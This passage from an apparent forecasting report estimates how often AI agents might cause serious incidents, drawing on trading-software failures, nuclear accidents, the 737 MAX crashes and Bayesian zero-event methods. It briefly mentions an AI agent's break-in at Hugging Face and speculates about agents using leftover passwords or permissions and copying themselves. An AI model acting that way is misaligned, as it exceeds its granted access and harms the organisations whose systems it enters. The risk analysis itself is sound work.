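After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on circuit breakers that pause trading in an individual share when its price moves too far. In November 2010 it also adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have automatic checks that stop mistaken or excessive orders before they reach an exchange. Knight was already subject to this rule in 2012, and later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under it (SEC, 2013).

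The record since 2010 therefore comes mostly from a regulated system. If the safeguards prevented many failures, that record will understate how often an unregulated technology fails. Small spikes give some idea of the safeguards' effect, because there are enough of them to compare rates before and after the safeguards were introduced. The rates below count spikes lasting up to two seconds, the limit that both Braun and colleagues and Henrichs and colleagues used.

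| Period | Companies studied | Spikes | Spikes per company per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 585 | 5.9 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,564 | 15.6 |

The companies differ from one period to the next, and the later data include trading outside normal hours, so this is not a reliable trend. American Airlines also inflates the 2021 figure, with 444 spikes on 28 January, when small investors were driving up the prices of several companies that professionals had bet against. Without those spikes, the rate would be about 11. Still, the data show no sign that the safeguards made small spikes rarer. Henrichs and colleagues think most spikes happen when traders cancel their waiting orders and leave gaps between prices, which neither circuit breakers nor checks on order size would prevent.

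Large crashes are too rare to show whether the risk has fallen. Braun and colleagues mention another flash crash in US shares on 5 February 2018. That makes one in the five years from 2006 to 2010 and one in the fifteen years after, a drop of two-thirds in the observed rate. If the yearly risk had never changed, there would still be a 44% chance that at least one of the two crashes happened in the first five years.

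There is better evidence that safeguards limit the damage once something has gone wrong. In the Flash Crash, prices stopped falling after an existing safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the $444 billion order, and the bank sold only 0.3% of the total, partly because its algorithm spread the sales over the day. Knight's system had no automatic stop and kept trading for 45 minutes.

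### Rates per year and per unit of trading

A reasonable period for counting large failures is the 20 years from 2006 to 2025, when programs did much of the trading. In two cases described above, Knight in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, a single firm's systems made more than $1 billion of unintended trades. That is 0.1 failures a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.36.

At least four sudden crashes or surges have affected a whole market. Besides the two in US shares, Kirilenko and colleagues mention a "flash rally" in US government bonds in October 2014, and Braun and colleagues mention a fall of almost 10% in the British pound in October 2016. Four cases in 20 years is 0.2 a year, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.5.

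Both counts are minimums, because they don't come from a systematic search of the world's markets. But some of the four market-wide events may have had causes other than programs reacting to each other. The dispute over the Flash Crash shows how hard it can be to establish the cause.

Rates per unit of trading are rougher still, but they are more useful for a technology whose use is growing quickly. The system that failed at Knight handled about 1% of US share trading, so twenty years of the whole US market equals 2,000 years of running one system that size. Knight is the only US failure in the count, so the rate is about one failure per 2,000 system-years. This averages over careful and careless firms, and it would have been far too low for Knight, which had no second check on new code and had already had one expensive accident.

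For market-wide crashes, E-mini trading volume is a convenient measure. About 2.4 million contracts traded on an average day just before the Flash Crash. At that rate, 20 years of trading would total about 12 billion contracts, which gives one crash in US shares per 6 billion contracts. Actual volume varied a good deal, so this figure is meaningful only as a rough size.

At a given failure rate per system, the expected number of failures grows with the number of systems in use. If 10,000 companies each gave an AI agent as much freedom as Knight gave its software, and were about as careful as the average trading firm, a rate of one failure per 2,000 system-years would mean about five serious failures a year, compared with one in 20 years for the US stock market. The damage from each would depend on what the agent had access to.

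### What carries over to AI agents

Knight Capital's failure began with old code that nobody had removed. Companies that use AI agents may leave similar hazards in place, such as old passwords that still work or permissions from a finished project. An agent that finds one might use it in a way nobody has tested.

The Citigroup case shows the risk of relying on human approval. Many agents ask their users for permission before risky steps, and a user who sees hundreds of requests may start approving them without reading. A fixed limit that the user can't override is probably safer, but such limits are easier to write for trading software, which can do little except place, change and cancel orders. A bank can cap the total value of an order, but no single cap would cover all the ways an agent with a browser, an email account and the ability to run code could do harm.

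The Flash Crash is most relevant to questions about many agents acting in the same environment. Testing each agent separately would not reveal a feedback loop like the one between the mutual fund's algorithm and the high-frequency traders. Agents that set prices or answer each other's messages could form similar loops, especially if many run on the same model and tend to make the same choices.

Agents usually act more slowly than trading programs, because a language model takes seconds or longer to decide on each step. One agent would need a very long time to make 4 million mistakes. People should therefore have more time to step in, unless thousands of copies are running at once.

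The biggest difference is that someone oversees an exchange as a whole. The futures exchange could see every E-mini order, knew which account had placed it, and could stop all trading at once. Exchanges also cancelled some of the trades made during the Flash Crash. AI agents work across email services, cloud providers and company networks that belong to different owners, and nobody can pause them all. OpenAI did not say the agent in the Hugging Face break-in was its own until five days after Hugging Face announced it. Many of the effects are also harder to undo. For example, nobody can recall stolen data.

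A forecaster should therefore treat 0.1 single-firm failures and 0.2 market-wide failures a year as low estimates for AI agents in similarly wide use. Trading records are even less reliable for estimating the size of the harm, because the worst recorded cases ended within about an hour and most prices in the Flash Crash recovered the same afternoon.

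## Industrial accidents as a comparison class

Regulators of nuclear power and airliners record operating time as well as accidents, so the records for both industries are better than those for computer worms or trading software. Nuclear power also provides the fullest test of a forecast about something new. In 1975, engineers calculated how often the core of an American power reactor would melt, before any reactor of that kind had had a core melt. The world's reactors have since run long enough to check such calculations.

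A reactor core melts if its fuel gets too hot. Even after the nuclear reaction stops, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the plant must keep cooling it.

### How the 1975 study reached its figure

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an earlier estimate, from a 1957 government report, that was based mostly on a poll of experts. They put the chance of a major accident at about one in a million per reactor-year. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power at the time, admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

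The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years. American reactors of the type he studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the 5% standard applied to worms above, that record ruled out only rates above about one melt per 67 reactor-years, so any much lower estimate had to come from calculation.

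Rasmussen's team used a method now called probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers often know how frequently pumps and valves fail, even if the whole system has never failed. They multiply the probabilities along each path to a meltdown, then add the results.

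Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts only if two backup pumps then both fail. If each pump independently fails one time in 100, the meltdown rate is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10 million reactor-years. But if 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the rate is about six times higher. A small error in the independence assumption can therefore change the estimate more than a large error in the pump failure rate.

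The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year across the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980. It gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Rasmussen's team accepted that they could not prove they had considered every path to an accident, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the result much.

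### Critics of the study

Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that the summary of the reactor study presented its low probabilities with far more confidence than the data allowed. Critics attacked it so fiercely that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". According to the NRC, the reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

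Supporters of nuclear power thought Rasmussen's study had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's estimates were most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so both sides of the dispute over the risk agreed that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainty.

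The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important. Regulators began taking risk assessment seriously again, although they used it more to find weaknesses in plants than to reassure the public.

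One core melt so soon after the study does not refute its estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with only that melt. If the estimate were correct, the chance of at least one melt by now would be about 22%. The observed rate of one per 5,000 also falls just inside the study's range. The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, so the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima test its general method rather than its estimate.

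### Core melts since Three Mile Island

The worldwide nuclear record is harder to reconcile with the calculated accident rates. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) took one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years as the most cautious of the usual calculated rates. That rate implied about one melt in the industry's history, but there had been three to five. They would have expected 0.1 large releases of radioactivity, but counted two to four.

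By January 2026 the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The table divides that total by the number of accidents on each of two lists. The longer list comes from *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) and includes smaller melts at commercial plants in France and East Germany. The table gives ranges because three reactors melted at Fukushima after the tsunami of March 2011.

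| Accidents counted | Fukushima as one | Fukushima as three |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3, or one per 6,850 reactor-years | 5, or one per 4,110 |
| Raju's list | 6, or one per 3,430 | 8, or one per 2,570 |

Raju prefers to count the Fukushima meltdowns as three events, because each of the three reactors also contributes to the total operating time. Three is the right count for estimating how many reactors will melt down, but one is better for estimating how often accidents happen. A single tsunami hit all three reactors, so treating them as independent cases would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

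The choice of accident list matters even more. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes research reactors and counts ten events, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts two major accidents, or less than one per 10,000 reactor-years. A forecaster could cite a real record for either rate.

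#### Why the calculations come out low

The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. Raju uses this example to show how engineers go wrong by multiplying small probabilities when one event can cause many failures.

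Sornette and colleagues also note that the usual assessment covers one reactor at a time, assumes that the reactor's staff take safety seriously, and leaves out deliberate damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, adds that assessments assume ageing causes no damage and that workers make fewer mistakes than they do.

Risk assessment specialists reply that critics misread the numbers. Many assessments cover only normal operation and failures that begin inside the plant, so nobody should expect them to match the total accident rate. Sornette and colleagues also accept that engineers use the results mainly to compare designs and decide what to fix. This is a fair defence of the method, but a forecaster needs the total rate, and a calculation that leaves out earthquakes or sabotage gives only a minimum for it.

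Raju goes further and rejects the figures that manufacturers publish for new designs. The French company Areva, for example, claimed about one core-damage accident per 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor. Starting with no preference among possible rates, Raju calculated that the accident record left almost no chance that the true rate was so low. The conclusion held when he let safety improve over time, but he capped the improvement at 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the average rate he observed, so his conclusion depends heavily on that cap. The accident record is good evidence against such claims about the reactors it covers, but weaker evidence about a new design.

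### What 174 nuclear accidents cost

Reactor core melts are so rare that a single one can change the estimated rate a lot. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) dealt with this by including much smaller accidents. They searched published reports for events at nuclear facilities, including mines and fuel factories, that had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They found 174 between 1946 and 2014 and put a dollar value on each, adding $6 million for every death.

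Researchers estimated the rate of nuclear accidents using only those that cost at least $20 million, since many smaller ones go unreported. They divided each year's count by the number of reactors in operation and fitted a Poisson model whose rate could change over time. The rate fell from the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor-year, or about one accident a year across the 388 reactors in operation.

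Costs followed a different pattern. After Three Mile Island the median cost fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the most extreme accidents became more extreme. The later costs fit a Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat-tailed losses:

P(cost > x) = (20 / x)^0.55, with x in millions of dollars

Under this formula, accidents ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times as rare. About one in 13 accidents above $20 million would cost more than $2 billion. With an exponent below 1, the theoretical average loss is infinite. In practice, the average of past losses is therefore a poor guide to future ones, because the next disaster may cost more than all the earlier ones combined.

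Wheatley and colleagues also found signs that the worst accidents form a separate class, which they call "dragon kings". In a test of only 15 accidents, four released much more radioactivity than the pattern of smaller releases would predict, perhaps because an accident that passes a certain point runs out of control. One of the four was Three Mile Island, where people nearby received about a sixth of the dose of a chest X-ray, so a very large release by this measure doesn't necessarily do much harm.

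The 2015 version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The 2017 version changed that period to 60 to 150 years. The estimate of Chernobyl's cost also changed, from around $30 billion in the first version to the $259 billion that the University of Sussex reported. The estimated rate of costly accidents hardly changed between versions, which suggests that forecasters can use the paper's accident frequencies with much more confidence than its accident sizes.

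Some nuclear experts argue that past accidents are a poor guide to future ones, because every reactor is different and engineers change the design after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem with every client and still find stable patterns. Their finding that accident rates have levelled off since 1990 supports this, at least for frequency. Their dollar measure is easier to criticise, because the third most expensive event on their list, at $15.5 billion, was a 1995 sodium leak at a Japanese experimental reactor that released no radioactivity.

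Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could happen within a decade. None had happened by the start of 2026. This is only slight evidence that they were wrong, because at their estimated rate there was about a one-in-three chance of no core melts in that time.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He set out this normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In his account, two properties make a system dangerous. Complex interaction means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with no time to stop and think.

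Perrow judged systems by both how complex their interactions are and how tightly coupled they are. A dam is tightly coupled but its parts interact in simple ways, while a university is complex but can usually absorb a mistake because little happens quickly. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much. Perrow thought extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

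A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts was more optimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organisations train constantly, keep backups, encourage people to report their own mistakes, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency.

Both theories suggest that a new technology's early years are dangerous. Perrow's theory implies that the first accident will probably be a combination of small failures that nobody listed, and that more accidents will follow for as long as the system stays complex and tightly coupled. The Berkeley view, high reliability theory, implies that the first accident is likely to come before organisations have learned good habits, and that the rate should then fall. Neither theory provides a numerical forecast.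 Both are also hard to refute, because a supporter of Perrow can say that a safe system has just been lucky, and a supporter of high reliability can say that any organisation with an accident wasn't reliable.

The nuclear record partly supports both sides. Accidents became less frequent, as the Berkeley group would expect, but the worst ones did not become milder. With AI agents, companies can partly choose how tight the coupling is. Making agents wait for approval before they change anything important loosens the coupling but slows them somewhat.

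### The second 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crash was the first fatal one for a new model, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to estimate how many more there would be.

The FAA had already told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault. By early December its analysts had calculated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or one every two or three years, unless Boeing fixed the software. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would deal with the fault correctly. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way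 and killed 157 people.

The FAA projected 15 crashes for a future fleet of about 4,800 planes, or one per 8,000 aircraft-years if each plane flew for 25 years. The much smaller fleet of the time flew a little over 100 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the projection implied only a 1% or 2% chance of a second crash so soon.

A forecaster with no model could have done better by using the fleet's crash rate. The fleet had flown for roughly 150 aircraft-years before the first crash, which implies about an even chance of another in the following four and a half months. Estimates made just after a crash tend to be too high, because the crash is the reason for making them, but this one was still much closer than the calculation, which depended on a guess about pilots. Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault crashed. The third, flying the Lion Air plane the day before its crash,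 landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

After a first incident, the hazard rate may be far above the long-run average because every other copy still has the flaw. The same is likely true of AI agents. Developers can change software faster than Boeing could, but only if they understand what went wrong.

### Learning from accidents that nearly happened

Analysts use precursor analysis to estimate how likely a near miss like that one, or precursor, was to become an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a cooling pump found to have been broken for six months. Analysts set that pump's chance of working to zero in the plant's risk model and see how much the chance of core damage rises. With the two pumps in the earlier example, the chance of core damage over those six months would rise from about 0.3 in a million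 to about 5 in a million.

The best-known precursor was on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant designed by the same company as Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power. After about 20 minutes, someone worked out what was wrong and closed a second valve. Engineers at the company urged it to warn other plants, but it had sent no clear warning by 28 March 1979, when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island. That reactor was near full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours.

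The NRC started a formal precursor programme after the Lewis group recommended paying more attention to such events. Adding up the chances gives an estimate of the accident rate:

accident rate ≈ sum of each precursor's chance of becoming an accident ÷ reactor-years

NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage at about 7% for Davis-Besse, 20% for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and 10% for a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. Together, that is 0.37 expected melts. American plants had run for about 370 reactor-years in the decade before Three Mile Island, so these three events suggest a rate of about one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, 20 times the 1975 study's rate. Nobody made this calculation at the time, and knowing about Three Mile Island may have led the analysts to take Davis-Besse more seriously. Even so, the evidence of a high rate existed before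 any American power plant of this kind had melted.

Precursors are useful because they are numerous. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a companion article to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reports that French operators record about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 as significant. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) combined a large set of precursors with general risk models and attributed 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant's systems. They calculated that designs addressing those causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years of worldwide operation.

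The method still depends on a model of how accidents unfold, so it can underestimate the importance of a near miss that could lead to an accident in a way nobody has thought of. It also relies on operators to report their failures. AI agents have many near misses, but few developers are required to report them.

### Rates to use for AI agents

Nuclear reactors spread slowly because each takes years to build and needs a licence, and still only 415 operate worldwide. Regulators therefore had time to investigate one accident before the industry had accumulated many more reactor-years of operation. A company can start thousands of copies of an AI agent in an afternoon, without a licence or new hardware of its own. Agents could accumulate the equivalent of the nuclear industry's first 5,000 reactor-years before anyone understands their first serious failure.

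This makes the early reactor record more relevant than the recent one. The first accident on Raju's list was in 1969, at Saint-Laurent in France, when the industry had only about 390 reactor-years of experience. Five of the six came in the first 5,060 or so reactor-years, by 1989, and only Fukushima has come since:

| Core damage at commercial reactors | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | 95% interval |
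|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1989 | 5 | about 5,060 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 430 to 1 in 3,100 |
| 1990 to 2025 | 1 | about 15,490 | 1 in 15,500 | 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 610,000 |
| Whole period | 6 | 20,551 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 9,300 |

Placing the dividing line just after an accident exaggerates the contrast. Rose and Sweeting also found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. The difference is still too large for a forecaster to apply the recent rate to a technology in its first years. For less severe accidents, the better choice is the rate Wheatley and colleagues found, about one accident causing $20 million or more in damage per 330 reactor-years.

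To apply these rates to agents, a forecaster has to decide what corresponds to a reactor. One reasonable choice is all of a company's agents, together with their access and safeguards, which matches the "system-year" used for trading software. If 10,000 companies gave agents enough access to do serious damage, the early reactor rate would imply about ten serious failures a year, and the rate since 1990 would imply fewer than one. The figure from trading software was five. Ten may be too low for agents, because even the early reactors had licences, trained operators and several barriers between a fault and a disaster.

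## Turning comparison classes into a probability

A forecaster who has rates from computer worms, trading software and industrial accidents still has to turn them into the probability of a specific incident that has never happened. It helps to estimate that probability first from the absence of past incidents alone, and then see how much the comparison classes change the estimate.

### The chance of something that has never happened

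Suppose AI agents have worked for n years without a certain kind of incident. Dividing incidents by years gives an annual chance of zero, which is far too confident if n is small. Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed the same problem when he asked how sure people could be that the sun would rise tomorrow, knowing only that it had risen every day so far.

His method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of an incident. At the start, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call a starting belief like this a prior. If the chance is p, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n, so each quiet year makes high values of p less believable. Averaging p with these probabilities as weights gives the chance of an incident next year:

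∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. An easy way to remember the result is to pretend there were two extra trials, one with an incident and one without. In an example from *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, someone who was late for their first two meetings has a 25% chance of being on time for the third.

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance before there are any data. It would have given George Washington, the first US president, a 50% chance of resigning, which seems much too high.

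The probability also depends on the length of a trial. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, calculates the chance that a new project succeeds within its first ten years. For the same project, the rule gives 83% if each trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year and 99% if it lasts a month.

The effect is smaller once there is a record, but it can still matter. After two years without an incident, the rule gives a 25% chance of at least one in the third year if the forecaster counts in years, and 33% if they count in days.

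A simpler rule, 1/(n + 1), leaves out the imaginary trial without an incident. After two quiet years, it gives a 33% chance of an incident in the third, and the answer is the same if time is counted in days. The chance of no incident is then 730/731 on the first day, 731/732 on the second, and so on up to 1,094/1,095. These fractions multiply to 730/1,095, or two-thirds, because almost everything cancels. But the rule gives 100% when n is zero, so it is useless without some record.

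### An upper limit: the rule of three

Sometimes a forecaster only wants to know how high the chance could be. A common way to set a limit is to find the value of p that would make so long a quiet spell only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons when n is above 30. The earlier limits for worms and reactors use the same 5% standard.

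An upper limit on a risk is a poor best estimate of it. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and had no cardiac arrests. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 3%. For a best estimate, they suggest 2/(5n), where n is the number of patients, which gives 0.4%. They also warn against combining several upper limits, because the pessimism builds up. A forecaster who splits an incident into four steps and uses the upper limit for each will get a probability far above what they believe.

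High estimates aren't always cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. She was the first to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000 for the false-positive rate, and at that rate the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. After consulting medical experts, Smith and his colleagues settled on a rate of 1/14,000, which makes the chance 5.3%, about three times as high. A company that overestimates how often its monitoring software raises false alarms could dismiss a real agent incident for the same reason.

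Winkler and colleagues also show how much the prior matters when nothing has happened yet. After ten trials without an event, the 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of the usual "neutral" priors is used. They conclude that analysts should put what they already know into the prior, as they did with a new dye for X-ray patients. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they assumed about the same risk for the new one, with a 5% chance that it was more than five times higher. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate fell to 0.02%. For the same 167 patients, the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%.

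### Counting exposure instead of years

Agents do far more work each year than the year before, so exposure is a better measure than the number of years without an incident. Suppose incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ per unit of exposure. Under the Poisson model, the probability of no incidents during exposure E is then e^(−λE).

The rate is unknown, so it needs a prior. A convenient choice makes the starting weight on each rate proportional to λ^(a−1). With a = 1, all rates start with equal weight. With a = 1/2, a choice named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, low rates get more weight. After exposure E without an incident, the weight on each rate becomes λ^(a−1)e^(−λE), which is a gamma distribution. The chance of no incident during further exposure e is the average of e^(−λe) over that distribution:

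∫ λ^(a−1) e^(−λ(E+e)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(a−1) e^(−λE) dλ = (E/(E + e))^a

The chance of at least one incident is therefore:

P = 1 − (E/(E + e))^a

If agents have worked for 3 million hours without an incident and will work for another million, the chance of an incident in that additional million hours is 25% with a = 1 and 13% with a = 1/2. With a = 1 and one more unit of exposure, the formula becomes 1/(n + 1), which is why that rule gives the same answer in days and years.

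### What growth does to the answer

Now suppose that exposure has always multiplied by g each year. If last year's exposure was 1, the year before had 1/g, the year before that 1/g², and so on. All past exposure adds up to g/(g − 1), and next year will add g. Putting these into the formula gives E/(E + e) = 1/g, so:

P = 1 − g^(−a)

| Yearly growth in exposure | Chance next year, a = 1 | Chance next year, a = 1/2 |
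|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 18% |
| 2 times | 50% | 29% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 37% |
| 4.6 times | 78% | 53% |

These chances don't fall as years pass without an incident, because when exposure doubles every year, the next year always contains as much exposure as all previous years combined.

The last row uses a recent estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with a measure of how well the chips run agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which dates the estimate to 18 November 2026, gives growth of only 2.6 times for total computing capacity. That is close to the 2.5 in the row above, which comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, where Josh You measured the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter.

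#### Why capacity is not risk

The 4.6 measures how much work the chips could do, but actual use may grow faster or more slowly. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) estimates that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of the best agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. It counts one continuously running session of a model as one agent. Li and Bye don't know whether there will be enough demand for that much work, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reported that demand seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes even more extreme growth. Monthly doubling would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, though these are researchers at one company and the pace can't last long.

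Some hours of agent work are also much more dangerous than others. An hour spent summarising documents adds as much to total use as an hour spent with access to a company's passwords, but it carries far less risk of a break-in. If agent use grew 4.6-fold in a year while better safeguards halved the risk per hour, total risk would grow 2.3-fold.

A little evidence suggests that harm doesn't simply follow capacity. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one, although capacity would have risen by almost half in those three months at a growth rate of 4.6 times a year. But a poll like this would miss a rare event, and most incidents that reach ordinary people don't involve agents.

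A more serious problem is that the formula gives the same probability for every event that has never happened. No agent has emptied a bank's accounts or started a war, so with g = 4.6 and a = 1 the formula gives each a 78% chance of happening next year. If someone listed 100 incidents without precedent, it would predict that about 78 of them would happen within a year. Avoiding this requires information about how hard each event is, which comes mainly from the comparison classes.

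### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson developed a method for using that information to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He used only the fact that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded by the end of 2020, deliberately ignoring how close they seemed to be.

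Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule implied that the researchers of 1956 had a 91% chance of success within ten years, which is implausibly high. Davidson therefore replaced the rule's starting chance of 50% with one based on four reference classes. These included ambitious technologies that a serious field of science was trying to build, and famous mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He considered all four arguments weak, and chose 1 in 300 a year from a preferred range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 to about 4%, or 8% when he also counted the growth in researchers and computing power.

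He ran a check like the one with the 100 incidents. If scientists were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade, then the yearly chance for each could not be much above 1 in 200. He allowed for up to 1 in 100. A forecaster can test a rate for agents the same way, by applying it to several other feared incidents and checking whether the total is believable.

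The second input is how firmly to hold the starting chance. Davidson calls this the number of "virtual successes", and it does the same job as a in the exposure formula. If the starting chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is:

1 / (N + n/a)

If the starting chance is 1 in 100, 50 years of failure lower it to 1 in 105 with a = 10, 1 in 150 with a = 1, and 1 in 600 with a = 0.1. Davidson found the first change too small and the last too large, and settled on values of a between 0.5 and 1.

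According to Davidson, *a* should be high if a forecaster has one closely related class whose members are all about equally difficult, because that is good reason to trust the starting chance. If there are several loosely related classes with very different rates, *a* should be low, so that a few years without an incident change the forecast a lot.

A forecaster can turn this advice into arithmetic. In a gamma distribution, a equals the square of the mean divided by the standard deviation. Suppose three comparison classes give rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 incidents a year. Their mean is 0.41 and their standard deviation is 0.45, so a is about 0.8, which is inside Davidson's range. The prior then also includes some imaginary exposure, b, equal to a divided by the mean rate, or about two years here:

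P = 1 − ((b + E)/(b + E + e))^a

With no record (E = 0), the chance of an incident in the first year is 28%. After three years without an incident, the chance for the next year falls to 14%. A standard deviation based on three numbers is very rough, but the method at least makes the prior depend on the evidence.

One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work, objected that a field like AI has no clear "first trial", so its probability is meaningless. Measuring exposure avoids dividing history into trials, but the forecaster still has to decide when to start counting. If agents could not have copied themselves in 2023, the fact that none did is not evidence that such incidents are rare. With a = 1, no imaginary exposure and a steady level of activity, the chance of a first incident next year is 25% if counting starts three years ago and 50%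 if it starts one year ago.

### Combining classes that disagree

The forecaster can also treat the same three rates as rival hypotheses. At a rate of r a year, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − e^(−r). For the three classes, this gives 59.3%, 25.9% and 2.0%. If the forecaster considers each class equally likely to give the right rate, the forecast for next year is the average of these chances, 29%.

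Quiet years then change the weights. A class with a high rate predicted an incident, so it loses weight when nothing happens. The chance of three quiet years is e^(−3r), and each class's new weight is that chance divided by the total for all three:

| Rate per year | Chance next year | Chance of three quiet years | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59.3% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 4.7% |
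| 0.3 | 25.9% | 40.7% | 33.3% | 28.7% |
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 94.2% | 33.3% | 66.5% |

The forecast for the fourth year is the average using the new weights, 0.047 × 59.3% + 0.287 × 25.9% + 0.665 × 2.0%, or about 12%. This is close to the 14% from the gamma method, which used the same rates differently.

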